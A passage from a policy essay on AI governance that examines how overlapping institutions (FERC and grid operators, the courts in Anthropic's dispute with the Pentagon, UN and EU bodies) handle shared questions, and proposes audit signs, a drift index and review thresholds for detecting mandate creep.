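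Concerns about who pays had disrupted a PJM plan ten days earlier. PJM had fallen short of its target for spare generating capacity and planned to take offers for backup supplies starting September 30. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026) explains that FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs, and PJM delayed the purchase. FERC wants to keep households from paying for data centers' grid upgrades, but it controls only how the costs are divided among transmission customers. States decide whether data centers pay a separate retail rate, so neither FERC nor the states can protect households alone.

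FERC has also avoided some of these questions. PJM's independent market monitor asked it to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it can serve them reliably. According to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), FERC had unanimously denied the complaint by April 2026 because the monitor had not proved that PJM's rules were unreasonable or that PJM was breaking them. The ruling rests on the burden of proof, so it does not settle whether PJM may turn a data center away.

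In November the grid operators filed new proposals. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes PJM's plan to study requests from large customers and power plants in a single one-year review. FERC had said in June that studying a large customer's request should take no more than 60 to 90 days.

### One decision, two courts

The closest real case on the rights side began with a contract. Anthropic opposed the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut its models out of military supply chains. He relied on two statutes, and Congress had required challenges under one of them to go to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases against the same decision.

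The courts reached opposite results. In August a California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her finding that the designation was retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security". On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the other designation, and said that national security assessments call for "more deference". It also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), while Judge Lin's ruling stayed in effect.

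Both courts were in the same position as the tribunal. To decide whether the government had treated Anthropic fairly, they had to assess whether Claude's restrictions made it a danger to military operations, which is a question for an evaluator. Judge Lin examined the government's reasons and found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The majority in Washington thought the department had enough evidence that the restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable.

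The judges also had to define the risk. The majority held that it depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in opposing the majority's wider definition, which it warns could turn ordinary license terms into grounds for exclusion. The warning is still relevant to AI bodies, because a tribunal that defers to another body on the facts may also let that body define the word that limits its power.

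### Four ways to handle an interlock

Founders can plan for interlocks in four main ways. One is referral with a deadline, in which the body hearing a case sends the other body the part of the question that falls under its mandate and waits a fixed time for an answer. In the Larch case, the tribunal could ask the standards body whether last year's pass still counts and give it 30 days to reply. Parliament would have to say what happens if no reply comes. If silence counts as a pass, a slow standards body can let dangerous models through. If it counts as a failure, a company can lose its electricity because the standards body did nothing.

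American law already has a version of this in section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the Energy Secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a reasonable time limit but leaves the decision to FERC. In 2017 Secretary Rick Perry used it to propose payments that would have favored coal and nuclear plants, and FERC's five commissioners unanimously refused. In October 2025 Secretary Wright sent FERC a proposal for connecting data centers and asked for final action by April 30, 2026 (Wright 2025). It would have had FERC claim authority over large customers that connect directly to the transmission grid, though Utility Dive reports that it was meant to avoid "even arguably affecting" states' rights.

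FERC missed the deadline. Two weeks before it, FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) responded to the proposal and committed the commission to act by the end of June, according to an article in the National Law Review. On June 18 the commissioners ordered the six grid operators under FERC's jurisdiction to justify or change their rules, but expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over how large customers connect. The Department of Energy (2026) still applauded the commission's action.

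So FERC turned down a larger formal mandate that another part of the government had offered it, unlike what Liu's ambitious officials would have done. But its reach grew in practice. FERC reasoned that data centers cause grid upgrades, that upgrade costs feed into the rates it regulates, and that it may therefore regulate much of how grid operators handle data centers. The argument resembles the IMF's macro-critical test, and its limits are about as hard to identify. Commissioner David LaCerte told the states that FERC "will not hesitate" to use its full jurisdiction if they do not act.

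The referral took about eight months. That is quick for national electricity policy, but the British authorities had only days to save Northern Rock.

A rule of deference is faster because one body accepts the other's answer. The tribunal would accept the evaluator's 3 percent, and nobody would examine the one-in-twelve chance of a false alarm. Deference also shifts power without changing any charter. The evaluator would still only test models, but its reports would determine who gets electricity. The European Commission approved the sale of Banco Popular in under two hours, which suggests that a formal second decision can add little when one body has all the expertise.

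In a joint panel, officials from several bodies decide the shared question together. This has worked for the IMF and World Bank, which have assessed financial systems jointly since 1999 under well-defined roles. But in 2007, Britain's three authorities coordinated without a clear leader and let a bank run start. A panel also needs continued support from all its parent bodies. The UN and OPCW's joint investigation in Syria ended when Russia blocked its renewal. For Larch, the evaluator, standards body and allocator could sit on a panel, but the tribunal could not, because it would hear the appeal. Each member body might also blame the panel for the result.

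Merger would turn some or all of the bodies into departments of one organization. Their questions would still conflict, but outsiders would find the conflict harder to see. A merged standards and allocation office could move the threshold to 3 percent to avoid a fight over 80 megawatts, and describe the change as technical. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power, and lost the trust of both sides in the nuclear debate. If the tribunal merged with any other body, it would have to judge its own colleagues.

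Referral works best between the allocator and the tribunal, since the tribunal can say what was unlawful and send the allocation back with a deadline. The evaluator and the standards body need little more than a fixed order of work. Deference on measurements is reasonable if a developer can pay for a second test. In an emergency, such as Larch's model helping attackers that day, somebody would need the power to act first and explain to the other bodies afterward.

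### One central body or several

The larger debate is whether to found one AI body instead of linking separate ones. Cihon and colleagues examined this question before most of today's AI institutions existed, using the history of international regimes for trade, the environment and other areas. They treated centralization as a matter of degree and took no position on what a central body should cover, though they suggested that it could govern a few closely connected issues or the underlying hardware.

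Their best evidence for a central body is a conflict between two environmental goals. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The ozone regime did its job well but made climate change worse, and governments fixed this only with an amendment agreed in 2016. They also argued that a central body costs less to run and makes it easier for poor countries and campaigners, who cannot attend every forum, to take part. A strong central body also influences other institutions. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization, even though no rule requires them to defer to it.

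The first argument against centralization is that negotiations among many countries are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38 percent. AI would have changed a great deal in that time. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit the whole effort. The stricter its rules, the fewer governments will sign. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a poor one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advised watching whether the existing bodies were coordinating themselves.

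Six years later there is still no central body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals modeled on nuclear institutions, expects that overlapping institutions may emerge instead. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) defends that outcome, arguing that networks of governments, companies and civil society may suit AI better than a single point of control. The argument draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries and water management. Those studies mostly concerned people who shared a local resource and would meet again, unlike governments competing for chips.

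*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Geith and colleagues that coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions. The survey found no hierarchy among them and only weak division by function. This undermines the usual premise of the debate, that the choice is between one body and several specialists. Existing bodies mostly overlap, so two of them may give different answers to the same question, while other questions fall outside every charter.

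Guey and colleagues also describe China's proposal for a Shanghai-based organization, open to any state, that would focus on spreading access to AI. In June 2026 it had no specified budget or voting rules. If it succeeds, there could be two centers instead of one, with different members and aims.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) makes a different objection. It reviews a 2025 book by Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and now resists the search for a single institutional blueprint. Chesterman agrees with Maas on this but argues that institutional design cannot be separated from the question of who holds power. States control markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. The Larch case supports him. Merging all four bodies would not have saved the captioning service, because Larch decided to close it.

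### Courts and finance ministries

But institutions can depend on each other and stay separate. A finance ministry cannot write a budget without guessing how judges will rule on disputed taxes, and judges depend on that budget for their salaries and buildings, yet neither has absorbed the other. In the United States, federal and state agencies have shared the job of regulating electricity since 1935. After a December 2025 FERC order on data centers built beside power plants, regulating such customers still takes local, state and federal bodies, according to an article in the National Law Review.

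Courts manage this partly by limiting what they decide. In 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce the population of its prisons to 137.5 percent of their design capacity, because overcrowding had made medical care unconstitutionally bad. The judges set the limit and a deadline, and the state chose whether to build cells, transfer prisoners or release them. A tribunal in the Larch case could likewise rule that the allocator must not count an easier test as equal to a harder one, then let the allocator divide the 2,000 megawatts again.

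Because of this restraint, a complainant may win and still get little. California was still moving prisoners years after the first lawsuits. Deaf users who lose their captions at work need a decision within the month, but an interim order in their favor would take electricity from another company while the case went on.

Courts and ministries also answer to the same constitution and legislature, which can settle a deadlock. When the Federal Reserve and the Treasury disagreed about crisis lending in 2020, the law let the Treasury decide, and the dispute ended within weeks. Between countries, there is often no such authority. When the German and EU courts disagreed about bond purchases in 2020, no higher court could choose between them, so the European Central Bank and German politicians had to work around the conflict. An international allocator of computing power would face much the same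 problem if a separate rights tribunal ruled against it.

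## Signs of mandate growth that auditors can track

Courts rarely see gradual mandate growth, and a body that repeatedly has to settle part of another body's question may not notice that its own work has changed. Ordinary records, such as timesheets, budget requests, and published government rules and appointments, can show both kinds of change. An auditor can look for eight signs in these records. Well-run institutions show most of them at some point, so finding one is a reason to ask the principal about it but doesn't prove mandate creep.

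| Sign | What to count | Where to look | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on core tasks | Share of staff hours spent on the tasks in the charter | Timesheets | Within months |
| Tasks without a legal basis | Tasks for which nobody can name a charter clause, law or written instruction older than the work | Work plans and budgets, compared with the charter | At the next yearly plan |
| Who proposed each new task | Author of the earliest dated document about it | Minutes, drafts, letters, pilot projects | Often years later, when files open |
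| New work without new money | New tasks that brought no extra staff or budget | Instructions compared with budgets; overtime | When the principal gives the instruction |
| Tasks ended and begun | Number and cost of each | Successive work plans | After about three years |
| Temporary powers renewed | Share of expiring powers that the principal extended | A list of end dates | On each end date |
| Posts in two bodies | People who work for two bodies that founders meant to keep apart | Appointment notices, registers of interests | On appointment |
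| Outside triggers | Other bodies' rules that take effect when the institution publishes a result | Searches of laws, licenses and contracts | When the other body adopts its rule |

### Staff hours and the drift index

Time on core tasks is the most direct sign, because it measures operational scope itself. The auditor needs a fixed list of tasks and the share of hours that staff spent on each in two periods. The *drift index* is half the sum of the absolute changes in those shares:

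$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |b_i - a_i|$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of task $i$ in the first period and $b_i$ is its share in the second. The shares in each period add up to 100 percent, so when one task gains a point, another loses one. The formula halves the sum to avoid counting each point twice. An index of 0 means the mix of work stayed the same, and 100 means staff have dropped every old task for new ones.

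Suppose that an imaginary AI evaluator recorded these shares:

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 80 | 45 | −35 |
| Standards | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Incident support | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| Licensing advice | 0 | 20 | +20 |

The absolute changes add up to 70, so drift is 35 points. If the evaluator had 100 employees throughout, work equal to 35 full-time jobs has moved.

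For each task that grew, the auditor looks for an instruction from the principal that predates the growth. If the ministry had told the evaluator in writing to help with incidents, but nobody had told it to advise on licenses, the 15-point growth in incident work is delegated expansion and the 20-point growth in licensing advice is mandate creep. The licensing advice would still count as mandate creep if a letter approved it a year later.

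The index can mislead, partly because it uses percentages and so ignores size. If the evaluator had doubled to 200 employees, the number of people testing models would have risen from 80 to 90 while testing's share fell to 45 percent. The ministry could still object to the licensing advice, but it couldn't claim that the advice had taken staff away from testing.

An auditor should compare each year with the first year under the charter as well as with the year before. An institution that moves 7 points in the same direction every year has moved 35 after five years, though each yearly comparison shows only 7. The index cannot detect problems that already existed in the first year, such as unauthorized standards work.

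Sampling error pushes the index up because the index uses absolute values, which cannot cancel out. An auditor who estimated the shares from 200 randomly chosen staff hours in each period would, on average, find about 4 points of drift in the evaluator even if its work had not changed.

Timesheets also leave out people who are not on the payroll. The European Court of Auditors' *Future of EU agencies* (2020), which assessed 37 agencies, found that agencies were increasingly outsourcing core tasks. They used about 1,500 IT consultants and temporary workers in 2018, alongside almost 9,000 staff. Timesheets would overstate drift at an agency that handed its core work to contractors while its own employees took up new subjects, and would show no drift at one that hired contractors for the new subjects.

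Many institutions have no usable timesheets, as the IMF's evaluators found. An outsider can then fall back on job postings, as Liu did.

### Legal basis and first proposals

An auditor can find tasks without a legal basis by asking the institution to name its authority for each one. Departments of the UN Secretariat already do something similar when they justify their budgets by citing the resolutions and other decisions that assigned the work, nearly 4,000 in all. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025), about 50 of the citations refer to mandates that appear inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, whose target year was 2015.

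This number is small, but it shows little about whether the other citations support the work. A department can nearly always find some resolution that mentions its subject. In the UN's development work, about half of the mandates are cited by two or more departments. Chen (2025) also points out in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* that departments follow different practices in deciding what counts as a mandate. An auditor should therefore read the cited text, at least for the largest tasks, and check that it calls for the task.

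A missing citation can also have an innocent explanation. The agency eu-LISA runs the EU's large IT systems for borders and justice. Legislators set such short deadlines for new systems that eu-LISA has to start preparing before they adopt the law, and it has sometimes received the money before then too, so for a few months, work that legislators intend looks like mandate creep.

The best clue to who wanted a task is who wrote the earliest document about it. The IMF's evaluators traced its newer strategies this way. The method works less well when requests are made in conversation. A minister may ask for licensing advice over lunch and receive a staff proposal the next week, and the file will list the staff as its authors. Officials can also draft the letter in which a minister instructs them, which makes their idea look like the minister's.

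Better records would help auditors track mandate growth. Under the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), the resolution that followed the UN's review, governments that propose a mandate should supply a short concept note giving the reasons, the expected cost, the existing mandates on the subject and the body that would do the work. These notes leave a dated record of who proposed what. But the resolution also offers proponents help from the Secretariat, so officials who want a task can still write much of the proposal.

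### Money, endings and renewals

When an institution takes on new work without new money, staff will have to take time from other work, and auditors can often spot the new work before the hours shift. The UN review found that more than 15 percent of General Assembly resolutions in 2024 asked for new activities "within existing resources". Such resolutions were more than four times as common as in 2000. At the European Medicines Agency, work funded by company fees grew by 31 percent between 2014 and 2018 while the number of staff fell.

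In both cases the work came from the principal or from applicants, so the sign suggests strain and perhaps future neglect. It is poor at detecting mandate creep, because staff usually need some spare money to start a project of their own. An institution with a generous budget could move far beyond its mandate without showing this sign.

Auditors can compare the tasks an institution has ended with those it has begun to see whether its work only accumulates. In about ten years, governments created more than 60 committees and other bodies that the UN Secretariat has to serve and closed more than 50, a net increase of eight. These counts give a committee that meets once a year the same weight as one that meets every week, so the balance may be less reasonable than it looks. An institution could also improve its ratio by splitting one old task into five and ending them all. Counting costs as well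 as tasks makes such splitting less effective.

The EU's agencies show less turnover. The auditors found that only one had ever closed, the European Agency for Reconstruction, in 2008. The Commission proposed mergers in 2007 and 2013, but Parliament agreed to neither.

Renewals of temporary powers are the easiest sign to monitor because they happen on known dates. But most powers have no end date, so an institution with no renewals may have no powers that can expire. More than 85 percent of the UN's active mandates contain no instruction about review or termination. Seven years after the EU institutions agreed that every agency should have either a sunset clause or a review clause, only seven of the 37 agencies had a sunset clause in their founding law and 13 had a clause requiring a review.

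A renewal can also be the right decision. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has urged Congress to consider extending the life of FirstNet, a broadband network for emergency services whose legal authority ends in 2027. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), GAO reports that a lapse would put $15 billion in scheduled payments at risk. Auditors should look for renewals made without reconsidering the mandate. Since 2010, more than half of the UN General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have been at least 80 percent identical to the previous version, though a small change in wording can matter a great deal.

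### Posts in two bodies and outside triggers

A person with posts in two bodies can carry one body's aims into the other from the first day. Jade Leung, for example, held jobs at Britain's AI Security Institute and as the Prime Minister's adviser. Auditors can easily find such double posts because governments announce most senior appointments, but the posts are hard to interpret because they can also mean very little. The EU's three financial supervisors have seats on one another's boards and don't always attend. Auditors who track only posts would also miss influence without a title, such as that of a former director whom staff still consult.

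Outside triggers are the easiest sign to overlook, because the institution itself does nothing. In the Larch case, the evaluator became far more powerful when the allocator tied electricity to the evaluator's test results, yet the evaluator's drift index would have stayed at 0. This is drift only in Heldt and Schmidtke's sense, where a rule stays the same but its effect changes.

Several EU agencies, including the European Food Safety Authority and the European Chemicals Agency, have for years written non-binding scientific opinions on which the Commission bases binding decisions. A weakness in such an opinion can lead a court to annul the decision. In one case, the Commission approved a chemical based on an opinion by the Chemicals Agency's committees. The EU's General Court annulled the approval because the analysis of less harmful alternatives had been insufficient.

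A search of laws and contracts finds only written triggers, so it would miss an informal one, such as hospitals no longer buying any model that the evaluator has criticized. Some triggers are what the founders wanted, since a testing body is useful only if others use its results. For each trigger, the auditor should ask whether the principal knew of it and whether the evaluator's tests are good enough for the kind of decision it triggers.

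### What three audits led to

Few auditors have examined institutions' scope on a large scale, and the UN's 2025 review is the most ambitious recent attempt. Secretary-General António Guterres launched it as part of UN80, the organization's 80th-anniversary reform program. A 2006 review went through mandates one by one, which proved unmanageable. This time the Secretariat looked at how governments create, carry out and review mandates in general, without judging the merits of any of them.

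On March 31, 2026, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on mandate reviews by 168 votes to 4, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Governments agreed to put a review clause in every new or renewed mandate and encouraged reviews every three to five years. They also asked the Secretary-General to list inactive, duplicative or completed mandates by the end of December 2026. A working group will consider the list and finish its work by April 30, 2027.

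Unless governments agree otherwise, the resolution's review of existing mandates will not cover those that created institutions. The review can eliminate a report or a committee meeting, but it will not normally assess whether an institution has outgrown its founding purpose.

So far the work has mostly produced tools. In May the working group wrote templates for concept notes and model clauses for reviewing and retiring mandates, and the United Nations Secretariat delivered its study of mandated reports at the end of June. The Center on International Cooperation's *Walk the Talk* (2026), a commentary from a research center at New York University, called the committee meetings that opened in October the first real test of whether delegations would use these tools. Chen had suggested a cynical reading, in which the Secretary-General could have confronted departments about overlapping work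 himself but used a mandate review to pass that responsibility to governments.

A law requires the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report every year on federal programs with duplicative goals or activities, and the 2026 report was the sixteenth. Since 2011, GAO has made 2,148 recommendations to agencies and suggestions to Congress. By March 2026, Congress and the agencies had fully or partly carried out 1,662 of them, or 77 percent. GAO roughly estimates that these actions have produced $774 billion in savings and extra revenue.

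The 77 percent rate is high, and GAO probably helps by publishing the status of old recommendations every year. The rate slightly overstates the result, however, because 610 items remain open, including at least 124 that count as partly addressed. Of the open items, 82 need action by Congress. Members had introduced bills on 30 of these, but none had become law in a form that fully settled the matter. Agencies can agree to share information without a new law, but only Congress can take a task away from an agency.

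The European auditors recommended that the Commission evaluate agencies in the same field together and consider mergers. The member governments responded formally within months, in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 22/2020* (2021). The auditors later checked all 186 recommendations in their special reports of 2020 and found that 52 percent had been fully implemented and 13 percent had not been implemented at all, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors reiterate their commitment to safeguarding finances and accountability*. Those figures do not separate out the report on agencies.

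Neighboring mandates remain a problem in the EU. In 2020 the auditors found that the chemicals and food safety agencies often assessed the same substances but exchanged little information. The Brussels Times' *EU auditors criticize anti-fraud bodies for inefficient co-operation* describes similar gaps between the European Public Prosecutor's Office and OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office.

### Relabeled work, neglect and the auditor's own mandate

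All eight signs depend on somebody deciding what counts as a task and as authority for it. The European auditors concluded that almost none of the agencies had significantly changed in scope, but they found in the same review that many had received additional tasks in the previous ten years. Both findings can be true if scope means the subject an agency deals with, but an auditor who defined scope by tasks would have reported widespread growth from the same evidence. Auditors should therefore publish their list of tasks before they measure anything, and have a second person classify a sample without seeing the first person's classifications.

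Audited bodies also learn what auditors look for. If the imaginary evaluator recorded its licensing advice as "explaining test results", testing would appear to have fallen only from 80 to 65 percent. Recorded drift would drop from 35 points to 15, all of it in incident support, and the 20 points of mandate creep would disappear from the records though the work had not changed. Staff could do this without being dishonest. A former senior IMF leader told Liu that "the mandate of the IMF has not changed", only the way the institution applied it. Auditors can detect this relabeling by reading some of the documents that staff produced in hours they recorded as testing.

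Institutions can also influence an audit in cruder ways. The EU's gender equality institute postponed its own evaluation by two years and spent the money set aside for it on something else. Several EU agencies reported more than 100 performance indicators, which could change from one year to the next, and few gave the previous year's results for comparison. A drift index would be useless for comparing years if its list of tasks changed as often.

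An institution can have a low drift index and still neglect its core work. The EU agency that monitors wholesale energy markets published a long list of tasks it had given low priority in 2018 because it had too few staff. An institution that cuts back all its work in proportion has a drift index of 0. The index also would not have changed when Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to one of its models, as long as the testers still recorded their hours as testing. An auditor should therefore count core results as well as hours. For an evaluator, the obvious figure is the share of major models it tested before release.

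An auditor's own mandate can grow by the same steps as the mandates it audits. GAO's yearly report began with duplication, but it also covers ways to save money or raise revenue of any kind. Its most valuable open item would equalize what Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, pays for the same service in different places. That could save $156.9 billion over ten years, but it has little to do with two agencies doing the same job. GAO may be right to pursue it, since Congress receives the report every year and has not objected.

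The UN Secretariat is both the reviewer and the main subject of the UN's mandate review. Nicaragua voted against the resolution partly because it thought the text gave the Secretariat "disproportionate" flexibility in evaluating mandates. The text reserves every decision on a mandate to governments, but it also gives the Secretariat new work, including an expanded registry of mandates, a catalogue of typical costs and support for governments that propose mandates. It tells the Secretary-General to make full use of existing resources for the catalogue and the support, so a resolution meant to curb unfunded mandates has added some. An auditor of AI bodies should publish its own drift index and have a charter with an end date.

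### When to ask for a review

These signs are more useful if the principal decides in advance how large a change requires a response. The thresholds below are proposals that nobody has tested. If an institution crossed one, the principal would have 90 days to state in writing whether it wants the new work to continue and who will pay for it. The statement should be public so that a minister cannot approve an expansion of the mandate in private.

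| Sign | Proposed threshold for a review |
|---|---|
| Time on core tasks | Drift above 10 points in a year, or 20 since the charter took effect |
| Tasks without a legal basis | Any task that takes 2 percent of staff time for six months without an earlier written instruction |
| Who proposed each new task | Staff proposed more than half of the new tasks in three years |
| New work without new money | Unfunded new tasks in two budgets running, or average overtime above 10 percent |
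| Tasks ended and begun | More than three begun for each one ended, over three years |
| Temporary powers renewed | A second renewal without a written review of results |
| Posts in two bodies | Anyone who both assesses a risk and helps decide what to do about it |
| Outside triggers | The first binding rule elsewhere that depends on the institution's results |

Some of these numbers have a basis, and the others are guesses. The ten-point threshold is well above the 4 points that sampling alone might produce in the evaluator's index. It also leaves room for emergencies. If half of the evaluator's staff spent a month working only on an incident, the yearly index would rise by only about 4 points. The overtime limit is the IMF's own target.

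The hypothetical evaluator would fail both because it drifted 35 points and because its licensing desk takes up a fifth of its time without an instruction authorizing the work. In a body of 20 people, though, moving two to new work produces 10 points of drift, so a young AI institute might exceed the limit every year while it was still getting established. For small bodies, a count of full-time jobs would work better than a percentage.

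Most EU agencies already divide their budgets by activity, so the thresholds could be tested on their past budgets. An analyst could calculate ten years of drift for each agency and see which ones crossed a threshold before legislators widened their founding laws, and which crossed one without any consequence. If nearly all of them crossed a threshold every year, the thresholds would be too low to be useful.
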